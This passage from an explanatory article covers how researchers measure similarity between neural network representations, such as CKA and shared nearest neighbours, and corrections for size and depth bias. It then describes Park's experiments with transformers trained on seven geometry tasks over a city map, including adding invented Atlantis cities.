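To test this, researchers need a measure of how similar two codes are. A common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A and B contain the two networks' activations for the same n inputs, one row per input, with the averages subtracted. Then

CKA = |AᵀB|² / (|AᵀA| |BᵀB|).

The CKA score is 1 if one code is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. Stretching one code in a single direction lowers the score. The two networks' codes for compass directions have a CKA of 17/(2.83 × 8.02), or 0.75, although both networks compute the same function.

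Another measure compares only nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculate the share that appears on both lists. To compare a language model with a vision model, they typically run the language model on captions and the vision model on the matching pictures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of the networks distorts these comparisons. If two networks have random activations with d dimensions each, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if they had 100 dimensions each, and about 0.5 if they had 1,000. The expected score for shared neighbours, counting k neighbours per input, is k/(n − 1) regardless of the number of dimensions. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is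 about 0.01.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Since nobody knows in advance which layers will match, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so larger networks could seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

To correct the score, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs so that the pairs no longer match, recalculating the score each time. They count a real score only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If they report the highest score over all layers, they also take the highest score for each shuffle.

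After this correction, the convergence seen with global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items they placed close together, even across vision and language models, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are close to which. Such networks would match the world much more loosely than if they also converged on the distances.

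Other studies also support a weaker form of the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that fit human judgements. But *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found that similarity scores distinguish matching picture-caption pairs only from obvious mismatches. Pairs that differed in a fine detail scored about as high as true matches. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), newer language models continue to become more similar to vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but two models of the same kind are still much more alike than a vision model and a language model.

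Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language codes. They attribute this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. They also found that vision-language models made fewer errors of certain kinds when built from better-aligned codes, which suggests that the mismatch has practical consequences.

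Convergence alone wouldn't show that networks have found the structure of the world, since shared data statistics or a few dominant easy features could also produce it. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that networks might also converge because training favours codes that tolerate noise in the weights, even though their tasks would allow many other codes.

### Seven tasks on one map

These possibilities are easier to separate in a world whose structure is completely known. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built such a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The transformers received code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions about them, but not the coordinates. The questions came from seven tasks: distances, angles, compass directions, areas of triangles, perimeters, whether a city lies inside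 a shape, and whether two lines cross.

Transformers trained on a single task learned to answer accurately, except on crossing lines, which none could learn when trained on it alone. But the shape of their codes depended on the task. The cities formed threads after training on distances, a curved sheet after training on angles, and separate clusters after training on compass directions. In most cases, a linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from these differently shaped codes. The similarity between codes, measured by CKA, was low and varied considerably even between runs on the same task.

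Training on several tasks made the codes more alike. Park compared transformers whose training shared the map but no tasks. Their average CKA rose when each was trained on two tasks instead of one, and levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks in the later layers. In a transformer trained on all seven tasks, the principal components showed a recognisable world map without a probe. The line-crossing task also became learnable when combined with any other task.

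This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' idea that more tasks leave fewer suitable codes. Neither size nor better performance can explain the rise in CKA, since all the transformers shared an architecture and those trained on one task were already accurate. But every task was about geometry on the same map, so the result doesn't show that text and pictures would lead to a common code. Park also calls the support for the Platonic hypothesis partial, because the study covers only one architecture and one kind of data.

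### Adding Atlantis

Park then tested whether a map-like code makes it easier to learn new facts. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and taught them to the transformer that had learned all seven tasks. He used 100,000 questions that included the new cities, all from one task, mixed with old material to prevent forgetting. If the transformer had added Atlantis to its map, it should have been able to use the new cities in the other six tasks.

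Whether the transformer could use the new Atlantis cities in other tasks depended on the task used to introduce them. It improved on every task after learning about the cities from angles, but after learning about them from distances, it could answer questions about their distances and did no better on anything else.

Training on distances even made training on other tasks less effective. Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distances often did worse. To see where the network represented the new cities in Atlantis, he fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the old cities and applied it to the new ones. The probe placed them fairly accurately when the network had trained without distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the network had trained with them.

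When another transformer learned the Atlantis cities from the start, along with all the others, the probe located them as well as any other city, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem. Park suspects that training on distances stores new cities in directions that the distance task can use but the other tasks don't. All the tasks can therefore share a map when the network answers questions, even though a change made through one task doesn't reach the others. CKA, like other similarity scores, could easily miss such directions.

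These results give designers a reason to train networks on varied tasks, which pushed the codes towards the map and even made an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. But a network with a good map may still put new facts in the wrong place. Anyone who adds facts should test them on tasks that the extra training didn't include, since the distance training would have looked successful if tested only on the trained task.

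It might be possible to spot troublesome tasks in advance. The distance task produced the most unusual code when trained alone, and the similarity between two tasks' separately trained codes partly predicted how well knowledge of Atlantis would spread. But this is a correlation found in small transformers, and distance was the only task that clearly caused harm.
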